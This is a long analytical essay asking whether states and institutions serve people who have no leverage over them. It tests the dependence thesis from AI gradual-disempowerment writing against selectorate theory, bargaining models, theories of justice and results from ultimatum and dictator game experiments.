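# Why institutions serve people who have no leverage over them

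## The claim that institutions serve those they need, and how to test it

Social scientists disagree about why states, firms and other large institutions give people schooling, medical care, income and protection. A common answer is that institutions depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers or voters, and treat them well to keep what they supply. Yet much of what modern states provide goes to people who supply little in return. In France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, tax revenue stayed below 10 percent of national income until the First World War and had reached 30 to 50 percent by 1980. Almost all of the growth went to education and childcare for the young, health care for the sick, pensions for the old, and income support for disabled, unemployed and poor people (Emmanuel Saez, *Understanding the Social State*, 2022).

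The hardest case for the claim that institutions serve those they need is a severely disabled child with no family, who will never hold a job, serve in an army or vote. States pay for such children anyway. In March 2024, local councils in England had 83,630 children in their care. *Managing children's residential care* (2025), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, puts average spending per child in a children's home at £318,400 for 2023-24, up by about a third in real terms over four years. That average covers every child in such a home, not only orphans or disabled children. The National Audit Office notes that councils have a statutory duty to house these children, so a council cannot lawfully stop when money is short. In the United States, the University of Kansas (2024) counted $80.6 billion of public spending on people with intellectual and developmental disabilities,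 and an average share of 2.57 percent of state budgets. A place in a large state-run institution cost $395,600 in fiscal year 2023, according to ANCOR's *Economic Impact of HCBS* (2026), a fact sheet from an association of home- and community-based service providers.

### The dependence thesis

Leverage here means the ability to harm an institution or to withhold something it needs. The dependence thesis is that institutions serve people because they depend on them, and to the extent that they do.

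In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper about how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely as a byproduct of relying on them for labour, taxes, military service and everyday compliance. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," and argued that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because those states needed them.

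The mechanism is competition between states. Countries that educated their people, respected their property and let them run their own lives grew faster and fielded stronger armies, and other countries had to copy them or fall behind. Rulers didn't have to understand this or be kind for it to happen. In his summary of the interview, Robert Wiblin concludes that democracy came from competitive pressure, not moral enlightenment.

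In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) give two reasons why a state or a company looks after anyone. People offer a return on investment, through taxes or profits, and they affect its hold on power, through votes or credible threats. A government that lives on taxes can raise more revenue by making citizens more productive, so it builds schools, roads and courts, and pays for a safety net so that people dare to take risks. Technology firms that compete for engineers offer perks such as laundry service. To show what happens when the return disappears, they use the example of the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people's work. Such a state gains from schooling only as far as it needs educated workers to get the oil to port. Drago and Laine argue that AI would put every state in that position if it replaced labour.

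Drago and Laine name Norway as an exception to their comparison, along with Gulf monarchies such as Oman that built welfare states under threat of revolt. In an earlier essay of the same title, Drago wrote that rentier states leave all but a few people in abject poverty in "most cases"; in the 2025 series, this became "many cases". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) combines the argument from oil with that of Kulveit and colleagues, but without this caution. It lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in Omani child mortality that Drago and Laine cite.

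Drago and Laine think need only partly explains the modern treatment of ordinary people. They list three causes: the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, affluence and technology, and the incentives of states. They think most people underrate the incentives, but they concede that the pull of incentives is "not absolute" and that cultures and governments have a lot of inertia. Their claim is therefore about where societies end up in the long run.

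The word "needed" in these statements has to be more precise before anyone can test them. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers badly, but that did not produce good treatment, because the workers could rarely refuse to work without terrible punishment. If the thesis is right, people are treated well because they can withhold what institutions need. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar correction about taxes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He doubts that paying them is the crucial link, and he attributes whatever influence ordinary people have to what they could do in response to bad treatment: strike, rebel, vote, or stop turning up for work.

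Duvenaud's sentence says that life can only get so bad for people whom a state needs. It implies nothing about people whom the state does not need. To turn it into a warning about the future, one has to add the assumption that people lose this protection when the state stops needing them. The case of the disabled orphan tests that assumption.

### Who has leverage, and who has none

A person can be in four positions relative to an institution. Some people have direct leverage because they can strike, emigrate, vote or riot. Some have leverage through others, because voters, relatives or officials act for them. Some have only past leverage, like retired workers, or expected leverage, like schoolchildren, and some have none. Most groups cited as counterexamples to the dependence thesis occupy more than one position.

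| Group | Direct leverage | Leverage through others | Past or expected leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pensioners | Votes, savings | Adult children who would otherwise support them | Decades of work and contributions |
| Disabled adults | Votes and, for many, work | Parents, siblings, care staff, service providers | Past work, for those whose disability came late |
| Children | Almost none | Parents | Future work, taxes and votes |
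| Prisoners | Prison labour, riots, in some countries votes | Families, lawyers, campaigners | Work after release, for most |
| Resident non-citizens | Work, taxes, the option of leaving | Employers, relatives who can vote, home governments | Possible citizenship |
| Foreigners abroad | Trade, migration, alliance; for some, nothing | Emigrants from their country, their own governments | Possible future trade or conflict |
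| A severely disabled child with no family | None | Care staff, charities, officials | None |

Pensioners are a weak counterexample. They no longer work, but they vote, so a government that cuts pensions risks losing votes at the next election. Children, who can't vote, are a somewhat better counterexample, though nearly all of them have parents and will eventually work.

Past leverage does not by itself explain why a state pays pensions. A retired bus driver cannot take back the driving he did in 1985, so a state that cares only about leverage needs some other reason to go on paying him. The one good explanation consistent with the thesis is that today's workers are watching. If the state breaks its promise to the old, people of working age learn that their own contributions will earn them nothing, and they can still strike, evade taxes or emigrate. On this explanation, the current workers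 have the leverage and the pensioner merely benefits from it. If the current workers would not react, the pension depends on something else, such as a norm of keeping promises. Expected leverage is simpler, because the state is investing in people it expects to need later, but this does not explain why it would serve a child whom nobody expects ever to work.

Even the last row of the table has an entry. Staff at children's homes vote and have unions, and disability service providers have associations that lobby legislators. ANCOR's fact sheet, for example, argues for public spending on the services its members sell. So few groups have no leverage of any kind. The most likely candidates are poor people in distant countries with which a state has no trade or quarrel, and prisoners who have no family and will never be released.

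The idea of leverage through others is incomplete, however. A mother votes for the party that promises to fund her son's day centre. Her vote explains why the party listens, but not why she uses it for him when he can do nothing for her in return. She does so out of care, meaning the weight that someone gives to another's welfare for its own sake. Some links in these chains are purely self-interested (a care worker wants her wages), but many are not, and in those cases the dependence thesis relies on a motive from rival explanations.

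### The rival explanations

Seven other explanations compete with the thesis or overlap with it.

Norms are shared expectations about how to treat others, which people follow partly because those around them do and disapprove of anyone who doesn't. In Saez's evolutionary version of this explanation, hunter-gatherer bands supported their young, sick and old long before there were states, and the modern social state does the same on a national scale. This is weaker evidence against the dependence thesis than it first appears, because members of a band knew each other, were often kin, and could expect a sick hunter to recover and hunt again. The people they cared for may therefore have had several kinds of leverage. The growth of the social state in the twentieth century has the same weakness as evidence, because it coincided with mass armies and wider voting rights, so norms and dependence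 both predict its timing.

An ideology is a worked-out doctrine about what institutions owe to people, and it can move officials and voters who gain nothing by following it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* (2004), one widespread doctrine is that a political community should make sure all its members can reach a minimally decent standard of living. Philosophers dispute how to justify this doctrine and how much it requires. Because it applies to members, it would by itself protect the orphan but not a foreigner.

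Legitimacy is the belief among officials and citizens that an institution has the right to rule, which makes them comply willingly. A government that let orphans starve might lose the willing obedience of other people. This explanation falls between the two camps, because these onlookers have leverage but use their moral judgement to decide when to exert it.

Elite altruism is care for others by those who hold power, and it matters most when few people hold power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the Kulveit paper, accepts that states lose an incentive to put citizens first once citizens' labour has no economic value. Its author expects power to gather among a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, and doubts that everybody would lose it. If that is right, what everyone else received would depend heavily on what those few people wanted, and the incentives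 in the dependence thesis would no longer be enough to determine it.

Voting by relatives is the most common form of leverage through others, but it is only partly a rival explanation, because the relatives use their votes out of care. Another motive is insurance, where people support a benefit because they may one day need it. Anyone can have a stroke or a disabled child, so a selfish voter could back generous disability services. But this motive should fade when people are sure they will never be in the same position, and most voters are sure they will never go to prison.

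Spillover is a benefit that reaches people without leverage because excluding them is impossible or costly. Clean air, street lighting and infectious disease control are examples. A place in a children's home is not spillover, because a council buys each place for one child and could save the money by not buying it.

Public opinion complicates several of these. Deservingness is the public's judgement of whether a group merits help, based on factors such as need and lack of fault, and it ranks groups differently than leverage does. Prisoners have some leverage because they can riot and many work, while an orphan with a profound intellectual disability can do neither. If leverage governs treatment, prisoners should do at least as well as the orphan relative to their needs, but if deservingness governs it, they should do much worse.

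### What would count against the thesis

Someone who wants to defend the dependence thesis can always find hidden leverage. The orphan's carers vote. A newspaper could embarrass the minister. Soldiers may fight harder for a country that would look after their children if they died. Each of these is plausible, and some are probably true, but a defender who may add them freely after seeing the result has a thesis that no fact could contradict. (Believers in altruism can play the same game, and discover a kind heart behind every concession to strikers.)

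To test the claim, a researcher first writes down what leverage a group has, who exercises it and roughly how much trouble it could cause, before looking at how an institution treats the group. Leverage found later counts only if there is evidence for it apart from the good treatment it is supposed to explain. Costly, lasting service to a group with no leverage of any kind would then be evidence against the claim, and so would finding that a group's treatment doesn't change when its leverage does.

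"Costly" has to mean costly enough that officials would gain something by cutting the spending. American disability spending meets that standard, since a finance minister would notice 2.57 percent of a budget. It is a weaker test of the explanation based on competition between states, because a burden of that size may be too small for rivals ever to exploit. A country could carry it for a century purely out of kindness without any visible disadvantage.

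"Lasting" needs a fixed period, or a defender of the claim can always say that more time is needed. A generation seems reasonable, provided it includes a recession and a change of government, because unprotected budgets are easiest to cut at those times.

"Service" should mean what people actually get, and survival, schooling and freedom from abuse are better measures of that than spending. The National Audit Office attributes the rise in English costs to a shortage of places and to private providers charging higher fees, and it finds that the children do not always receive the support they need. In the American figures, supported living in the community costs an average of $46,600 a year, less than an eighth of the cost of a place in a large state institution. Part of the gap may exist because residents of the institutions have greater needs, but it does not show that they receive eight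 times the care.

The best evidence on the effects of changes in leverage comes from natural experiments, in which a change such as a new voting law reaches some places or groups before others, so researchers can compare them. The usual problem is that a public that gives a group the vote may already have come to think better of that group, and might have spent more on it anyway.

The phrase "because, and to the extent that" combines two claims, and the two findings bear on different ones. The weaker claim is that a group receives more service when it has more leverage, other things equal. The stronger claim is that a group with no leverage receives little or no service. Evidence that treatment stays the same while leverage changes would count against the weaker claim. Decades of good care for people with no leverage would refute the stronger claim but not the weaker one, because a group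 could receive a decent minimum out of care or principle and still get more whenever it could make trouble. Warnings about a world in which AI systems need nothing from people depend on the stronger claim, or at least on the view that whatever service people still received without leverage would be too little to live on.

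## What theories of bargaining and political survival predict for the powerless

Several formal theories of politics assume that everyone is selfish. This makes them useful for testing the dependence thesis, because they predict what people without leverage would receive if nobody cared about them and no norm protected them. In these theories, such people would often receive something, but how much depends heavily on how easily a ruler can keep a benefit from people she doesn't need.

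### How a ruler buys support

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out selectorate theory in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and developed it at book length in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the senior officers under a military junta. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

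The ruler can spend her budget on private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as bribes, state monopolies and padded contracts, go only to coalition members, while public goods, such as honest courts and national defence, benefit everyone in the country. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend, so she wants to stay in office as cheaply as she can.

Suppose a country has 100 people and a budget of 100. If the ruler spends all of it on a public good, each inhabitant gets a benefit worth 2. A ruler who needs 10 supporters can pay them 10 each, and they'll prefer the money. If she needs 60, she can pay them only 1.67 each. The 60 would rather have the public good, so she buys it, and the 40 people outside the coalition get 2 as well.

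Those 40 people have no leverage, and their welfare plays no part in the ruler's decision. She buys the public good because she needs more than 50 supporters, and dividing 100 among that many would give each of them less than the 2 they get from the public good. The total benefit to the country doesn't matter to her either. When she needs only 10 supporters, she pays them 100 in total instead of buying a public good worth 200 to the country.

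The example leaves out the ruler's rivals. In the full model, a challenger appears in every round and can promise to spend the entire budget on his own coalition, but nobody knows whom he will keep once he has won. If he needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 100, someone who defects to him has a one-in-ten chance of staying in favour.

This lets the ruler underpay her own supporters. Suppose she pays only in private goods, and people value each round's payment at 0.9 of the previous round's. In the model, she can then keep her ten supporters loyal for about 1.1 each per round, leaving 89 of the 100 for herself. A loyal supporter expects 1.1 a round indefinitely, worth about 11 in total. A defector gets 10 at once and then a one-in-ten chance of 1.1 a round, worth about 1 more, for the same total of 11. If the selectorate had only 20 members, a defector would have an even chance of remaining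 a paid supporter, so the ruler would have to pay about 1.8 each.

So being needed as a group isn't enough to secure good treatment. The ruler needs ten people, but any ten will do, and each has little leverage if a replacement is easy to find.

The example with 60 supporters works if the ruler falls as soon as fewer than 60 people back her. In the full model, however, a challenger needs 60 supporters of his own to replace her, so she can survive with 41 people who refuse to join him. Those 41 would rather have private shares of 2.44 than a public good worth 2, and everyone else loses out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues believe such supermajority systems are rare. The original result also holds if the public good is valuable enough. If it is worth 3 per person, a ruler who must keep 45 supporters would buy it, and 55 outsiders would benefit.

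If people want both public and private goods, the ruler generally provides a mixture, and outsiders get only the public goods. In systems without a supermajority rule, what outsiders get grows with the size of the coalition and shrinks as the selectorate grows. It also grows with the budget, so a richer state does more for people its ruler doesn't need, even if the ruler's motives are the same.

That last result assumes that rulers have money to spend without taxing anyone. When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add taxes to the model, rulers with small coalitions tax the population heavily and pass the proceeds to their supporters. An outsider with an income can then lose more in tax than the public goods are worth to her.

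The theory also describes one way outsiders can gain leverage. Members of a very small coalition resist newcomers because each one dilutes their shares. Once the coalition passes a certain size, its members favour expansion, because a larger coalition forces the ruler to spend more on all of them. Courtiers who once helped a king keep the court small may then, out of self-interest, push him to widen it.

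### When exclusion is cheap

The outsiders in the example benefit because the ruler can't supply 60 people without supplying all 100, or would save nothing by excluding the other 40. This is roughly true of national defence but not of a clinic.

Suppose the budget of 100 could pay for 100 clinic places, each of which costs 1 and is worth 2 to the patient. A ruler who needs 60 supporters can buy places for them, turn the other 40 people away, and have 40 left over. If checking identity cards at the door costs 5, she can still pay each supporter about 0.58 in cash on top of the treatment. She has money for such payments as long as excluding people costs less than the 40 it saves.

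A club good is a benefit that members share and others can't use. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, show that the theory's prediction that large coalitions lead to public goods depends on modelling choices its core assumptions don't justify. Leaders of more inclusive regimes may be more likely to provide club goods instead. If that's right, a broad coalition helps its members and implies much less for anyone outside it. The benefits that spill over to outsiders could also shrink because identity checks became cheaper, with no change in anyone's leverage or feelings.

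Even where spillover is large, outsiders receive only what insiders wanted for themselves. A blind orphan benefits from clean water and from a vaccination campaign that insiders support because infections spread. But a selfish coalition has no reason to pay for her Braille teacher or her place in a children's home, so she gets those only if someone with leverage wants them for her.

The model rules this out by assumption, since members of the selectorate value only their own benefits and their attachment to a particular leader. Small amounts of care would change its results. In the example of the ruler with ten supporters, each supporter would prefer the public good to private payments of 10 if she gave every other person's welfare more than about 7 percent of the weight she gives her own. (Mohseni uses a bargaining model to study a similar question about AI systems.) The calculation is generous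 in assuming that she cares equally about all 99 other people, most of them strangers, since real people care much more about relatives and friends.

### Does coalition size explain what governments provide?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that civil liberties and many measures of health, education and social security improve as coalitions get larger. But countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, and the estimates of coalition size come from data that other researchers use to measure democracy. Democracies might treat people better because of their norms or political culture, regardless of how many supporters a leader needs.

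Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the 2003 book's statistical method removed from the measure of democracy everything that overlapped with coalition size. This credited the whole overlap to coalition size and gave the same estimates of its effect as leaving democracy out altogether. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy directly, most of the important findings disappeared. For government spending as a share of national income, the coefficient on coalition size changed from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions were associated with lower spending.

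In a 2008 reply, the theory's originators accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts both public goods and private benefits, according to the abstract on the research index ScienceGate. Outsiders may well do better in democracies, but these cross-country data can't show whether that is because rulers need more supporters or because of something else about democratic societies. The evidence is therefore weak on the point that matters most for the dependence thesis.

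Comparisons within one country avoid some of this problem, since its districts share a constitution and much of a political culture. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. This supports the claim that coalition size affects what governments buy. Its support for the claim about public goods is less clear, because anyone can use the roads built in districts with smaller coalitions, while officials can easily withhold electricity from particular homes in districts with larger ones.

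### Why a bargain between rich and poor leaves minorities out

Selectorate theory treats outsiders as a single group. In *The Political Economy of Liberal Democracy*, Mukand and Rodrik (2017) observe that many countries hold fair elections but still mistreat minorities. They distinguish three kinds of rights, each of which mainly benefits a different group. Property rights protect the wealthy elite from expropriation. Political rights let the majority choose the government through free elections. Civil rights guarantee equal treatment in areas such as justice, security, schooling and health care, and matter most to ethnic, religious or other minorities.

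On their account, mass democracy usually began as a trade. Industrialisation, wars and the end of colonial rule produced organised movements that could threaten the elite. The elite gave them the vote, and in return they accepted limits on how much they could take from property owners. A poor minority had nothing to offer, because it lacked the elite's money and the majority's numbers and so could make no credible threat. The elite could buy its own schools and security and had little reason to pay for anyone else's.

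The formal model shows how much the majority would lose under equal treatment. It assumes that groups want different kinds of public services, such as schools that teach in different languages, and that a service is worth less to people who wanted a different kind. Mukand and Rodrik illustrate the model with a majority and a minority that want opposite things. If national output is 100 and the elite receives 60, their chosen parameter values give the majority a net gain of 9 from taxes and services under electoral democracy. The minority gains nothing, because the services are worth only as much to it as the tax it pays. Under liberal democracy, where the government must compromise between the two, each group gains 6. The majority therefore loses a third of its gain, and nobody in the negotiation compensates it.

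To see which regime emerges, Mukand and Rodrik let the elite make an offer under threat of revolution. The majority accepts or revolts, and the minority then decides whether to join. Solving their equations with the illustrative values gives the following outcomes:

| Elite's share of income before tax | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 73 percent | Liberal autocracy: no democratic elections, but no discrimination |
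| About 73 to 74 percent | Liberal democracy |
| About 74 to 82 percent | Electoral democracy without civil rights |
| Above about 82 percent | Attempted revolution |

The position and narrow width of the second band depend on the values chosen, so they aren't estimates for any real country. As the majority and minority come to want more similar things, liberal democracy expands to fill the third band. The order of the bands is still informative, because at lower levels of inequality the elite can avoid elections altogether, while at higher levels the majority won't accept a regime in which it has to share.

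Mukand and Rodrik also assume that every side keeps to the bargain. They expect that dropping this assumption would make liberal democracy even rarer, because the elite and the majority have more power than the minority to rewrite the rules later.

They allow three main exceptions, which work in quite different ways.

The first exception is a society with only weak identity divisions. A minority there has no more leverage than anywhere else, but the majority gains little by discriminating against it. Their example is South Korea, where a coalition of workers and students won democratic elections in 1987 and observers widely recognised the country as a liberal democracy within two decades. This exception therefore does little for people whose needs differ from the majority's, such as a severely disabled child, whose needs are unusual even in the most homogeneous country.

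In the second exception, the elite belongs to the minority and wants civil rights for itself. South Africa's white rulers had wealth and control of the state, and in the negotiations that led to the 1994 transition they sought protection from a future black majority government. The 1996 constitution included a detailed bill of rights. Poor white South Africans had leverage through others, since rich whites did the bargaining. The bill's general ban on discrimination also protects other minorities, for whom the benefit was closer to spillover.

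Ideology, which the model leaves out, may also have mattered in South Africa. The African National Congress, the main party of the black majority, adopted a Freedom Charter with elements of a bill of rights in 1955, almost forty years before it negotiated with the government. That looks more like ideology than a concession to white leverage, though ideology and leverage may both have been necessary.

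The third exception arises when the majority is too small to win without allies, or when no group has a clear majority. The minority then has direct leverage. In 1943, Lebanon's communities agreed to divide the main offices of state among themselves. None could expect to rule alone, so each had a reason to respect the others' rights. Mukand and Rodrik attribute the civil war of 1975 to 1990 mainly to an influx of Palestinian refugees that upset the balance, and say that foreign intervention made matters worse. On this reading, protection ended when the distribution of leverage changed, as the dependence thesis would predict.

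A minority whose support is needed may still side with an autocratic elite. When the gap between majority and minority is wide, the elite can offer the minority equal treatment, and the minority may do better by accepting than by joining a revolution that would put the majority in charge.

A very rich elite that shares no identity with a minority may also prefer liberal democracy simply to reduce its own tax bill, because majorities want lower taxes when they have to share public services with a minority. The minority then benefits from the elite's leverage, even if the elite doesn't care about its welfare. This protection is unreliable, because the elite would have no reason to defend the minority if there were a cheaper way to avoid taxes.

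### The evidence on civil rights

Mukand and Rodrik scored 196 countries for 2014, using unpublished data from the monitoring organisation Freedom House. The median was 0.75 out of 1 for political rights and 0.50 for civil rights, which fits their claim that elections are easier to obtain than equal treatment. They counted a country as a liberal democracy if it scored above 0.8 on both. This gave 47 liberal democracies and 43 electoral ones, a surprisingly even split given that their theory treats liberal democracy as the exception.

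The civil rights score is also an imperfect measure of how states treat the powerless. It averages scores for judicial independence, the rule of law and equal treatment. The elite and the majority want the first two for their own benefit, and a country with full marks on both could pass the threshold with only half marks for equal treatment.

In Mukand and Rodrik's regressions on data for 2010, more ethnically diverse countries had weaker civil rights but no clear disadvantage in political rights, as the model predicts. This result held across 175 countries but disappeared in a sample of 132 when they added income inequality and a marker for the 15 countries with the least inequality and the least ethnic diversity. Those 15 countries scored 0.18 higher on civil rights than the other variables would predict. However, 13 of them are in Europe, and the regressions adjust for income but not for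 history or political culture. Mukand and Rodrik call the results preliminary. The results are about equally consistent with the bargaining account and with the view that long-established norms protect minorities.

### Does justice cover people who cannot bargain?

Philosophers have long asked whether people without leverage have any claim to justice. In the eighteenth century, David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to make their resentment felt. He thought people would be obliged, out of humanity, to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply to them.

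Hume thought that creatures too weak to resist humans could still be treated kindly, but would have no right to demand it. They could not go to court if people stopped being kind when it became inconvenient. English councils, by contrast, have a legal duty to house children in their care, and a court can enforce it, though the children depend on other people to have made the law and to bring the case.

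In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), extracted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004), David Gauthier tries to show that selfish people have good reason to accept moral limits on what they do, because everyone gains from an agreement to accept them. Each person judges the agreement by her stake, the gap between the least she could accept and the most she could demand before the others would do better without her. Gauthier argues that rational people settle on the agreement in which the largest concession anyone makes, as a proportion of her stake, is as small as possible.

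Say two people could produce 10 and 20 alone, and 50 together. The first could demand anything from 10 to 30, and the second anything from 20 to 40. If each concedes half of their range, they end up with 20 and 30. Now add a third person whose cooperation produces nothing extra. The most she can demand is what she would have had alone, so she gains nothing from the agreement.

Gauthier accepts that, among unequals, the stronger party may gain most from coercion and would have no reason, on his theory, to hold back. He notes that humans benefit from horses without cooperating with them. He also says that modern medicine transfers more and more benefits to people who lower the average level of well-being, and that these people fall outside the moral relationships his theory supports. He exempts the elderly because they have already earned their benefits by working.

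Gauthier argues that people who reliably keep fair agreements do better over time than people who break them whenever it pays, because others are willing to cooperate with them. A society of such people would keep paying the pension of a retired bus driver who can no longer withhold anything. But it would owe nothing to a child who could never have been party to the agreement.

Gauthier says that his theory is meant to justify moral behaviour, not explain it, and that it explains conduct only to the extent that people act rationally. It doesn't predict what states do, so government spending on severely disabled orphans doesn't refute it. He could reply that governments give more than rational agreement requires. Proving the theory also wouldn't show that they will stop.

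In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan calls views like Gauthier's "justice as reciprocity". They make a person's rights depend on strategic capacities, the abilities to contribute to others or to harm them, which are close to what leverage means here. Buchanan contrasts these views with "subject-centered" justice, which bases rights on people's needs or nonstrategic capacities.

The first of his two main arguments is that reciprocity has consequences almost nobody would accept. If only potential contributors have rights, then using people who cannot contribute in experiments on pain violates no one's rights. He points out that American law gives all persons the same basic rights whether or not they can contribute.

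His second, more original argument is that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how a society organises its work. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability might be unable to manage the contracts and written instructions of a modern economy, yet participate fully in a band of hunter-gatherers. More capable people may prefer the complicated system because it makes them richer, even though it shuts others out. Choosing between such systems requires deciding whose interests count, and a theory that starts from the contributors under an existing system gives no way to judge whether that choice was fair.

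This seems right, but it mainly helps people who are close to being able to contribute. A child with profound disabilities might be unable to contribute under any arrangement, so for her Buchanan has to rely on his first argument and on the claim that her needs matter in themselves. That claim will not persuade someone who finds Gauthier's conclusions acceptable.

Buchanan's account, as Farrelly describes it, leaves considerable room for reciprocity. He allows that people who contribute to a joint enterprise can earn a special claim to its product, so long as everyone else may still have a right to some minimum. This moral view parallels the claim that leverage gets people more, which doesn't imply that people without leverage get nothing.

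Buchanan also argues about what people are owed, so he doesn't explain why any government provides it. A moral view affects conduct when enough legislators, judges and voters believe it, and a false view could do this too. His example of American law is evidence that many people with power have acted on something like subject-centred justice, but it doesn't show why they came to believe in it.

Other philosophers have tried to include disabled people in the bargain itself. John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), he assumed that everyone would be a fully cooperating member of society throughout adult life, and left severe and permanent disability for legislators to address later. Cynthia Stark proposes dropping that assumption when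 those people go on to write a constitution.

Lawrence Becker goes further and argues that even selfish, hard-bargaining people would agree to provide for disability, because they know that they or people they love may come to need help. They want insurance for themselves, as in pension models where the middle-aged voter is decisive, and they care about their loved ones. This gives them good reason to pay for help after a stroke or an accident. They have less reason to pay for help with a condition that begins at birth, since adult bargainers know they have escaped it, though a child or grandchild might still have it. An orphan with such a condition benefits only if the scheme is too general to exclude her or if its designers choose to include her.

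## Laboratory experiments on how people treat those who cannot answer back

Selectorate theory assumes that rulers are selfish and give outsiders only what they can't easily withhold. Real people may be more generous. Laboratory experiments can test this because an experimenter can remove a person's leverage and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with pensioners or prisoners.

### With a veto and without one

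In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, one person proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger. They split it that way if the stranger accepts, and neither gets anything if she refuses. In the dictator game, the stranger cannot refuse the split.

If everyone were selfish and expected the same of others, proposers would offer the smallest coin available, recipients would take it, and dictators would keep everything. Most people don't behave like this. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) combined the results of many such experiments and found that dictators gave away 28.3 percent of the money on average, and that 64 percent gave something. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues did the same for ultimatum games in 2004 and found that proposers offered 40 percent on average, and that recipients refused about one offer in six.

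The gap of roughly 12 percentage points appears to be what recipients gain from having a veto. If so, a recipient without one would still get about 70 percent as much.

Even a completely selfish proposer may offer 40 percent for fear of refusal, so the ultimatum offer doesn't reveal how much of it comes from care. A dictator may also feel responsible for a helpless stranger in a way that a proposer doesn't feel responsible for someone who can refuse. If so, removing the veto removes fear but adds a sense of duty, and the gap between ultimatum and dictator offers measures only the difference between the two effects.

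Giving to the powerless also depends a lot on the details of the game. In the impunity game, a recipient can turn down her own share, but the proposer keeps his regardless. The Wikipedia article *Ultimatum game* describes a 1995 experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick in which the outcome expected of selfish players rose from 30 percent of cases to nearly 100 percent once recipients could no longer punish the proposer. These proposers were much less generous than Engel's average would suggest.

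### Is it better to have no power than a little?

In *Less power or powerless?*, Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) studied degrees of power between a full veto and no veto. They used the delta game, a version of the ultimatum game in which a refusal multiplies both people's shares by a number, delta, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10 euros. If delta is 0, refusal destroys all the money, as in the ordinary ultimatum game. If delta is 0.5, refusal leaves the proposer with 4 euros and the recipient with 1, and if it is 0.9, they are left with 7.20 and 1.80. If delta is 1, refusal changes nothing and the proposer is effectively a dictator. Refusal costs the proposer 1 − delta times the 8 euros he kept, which is 8 euros, 4 euros, 80 cents and nothing in these four cases. Unless delta is 1, each euro he loses costs the recipient 25 cents, so delta changes her leverage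 without changing the price of using it.

Handgraaf and colleagues found that proposers lowered their offers as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but raised them when recipients had no power at all. Their explanation, for which they found statistical support, is that proposers still see a recipient with a weak veto as an opponent, but feel a social responsibility towards one with no veto. This is consistent with an earlier study by van Dijk and Vermunt in which, according to the summary in *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, dictators felt more strongly than ultimatum proposers that they ought to share fairly.

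Recipients did not predict this. They preferred more power to less, especially when less meant none, and they expected more power to bring them more money.

If the result is right, the weaker claim in the dependence thesis, that more leverage brings better treatment, fails among people with little or no leverage. The result would also give a reason, separate from deservingness, why prisoners who can riot might fare worse than orphans who can't. The prisoners have just enough leverage for officials to treat them as opponents.

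The closest thing to a replication is *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining* (van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues, 2016), which added the delta rule to a trust game. In this game, one person can either divide 20 chips herself or let someone else divide 60. In the main test of generosity, 156 students at Leiden University played the second role and were told that the first person had trusted them with the 60 chips. They gave her an average of 27.8 chips when she had a full veto, 25.4 when refusal would halve both shares, and 27.7 when she had no veto. The average was lowest in the middle condition, as Handgraaf and colleagues would predict, but differences this small could easily be chance.

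The trust game isn't a very clean test of the idea, because the students had a reason to return a favour. The first player was also fictional, and each student was paid €3.50 however they divided the chips.

In a companion experiment, 84 other students took the role of the person who decides whether to trust. Without a veto, half of them handed over the decision, and on average they expected about 16 of the 60 chips. With a full veto, 81 percent handed it over, and they expected 24. People without power again expected to get much less than they would have received.

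Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, found that people did not give extra to the powerless. They put 256 students in Finland into groups of four for 20 rounds. One member of each group, the proposer, divided 100 points among all four and had to give each of the others at least 10. From the third round, in most groups, the other three could spend some of their points on a joint attempt to wipe out whatever the proposer had kept. Spending more raised their chance of success, by an amount that varied between groups.

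| How hard it was to block the proposer | Average offer to the three others | Part of the offer above the compulsory 30 | Successful blocks per group in 18 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | 51 | 21 | none |
| Hard | 52 | 22 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 63 | 33 | 4.3 |
| Easy | 66 | 36 | 6.0 |

An equal split would have given the three others 75 points. The third column is more revealing because the rules forced every proposer to hand over 30. Proposers whom nobody could block gave away 21 of the 70 points they controlled, or 30 percent, close to Engel's average for dictators. Proposers who could easily be blocked gave up about half.

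The threat of being blocked was enough to change proposers' behaviour. In the groups where blocking was easy, the average offer rose from 56 to 67 in the round when proposers learned of the rule, before anybody had used it. Where blocking was hard and hardly ever worked, recipients gained almost nothing from the right to try, since offers were about the same as where blocking was impossible.

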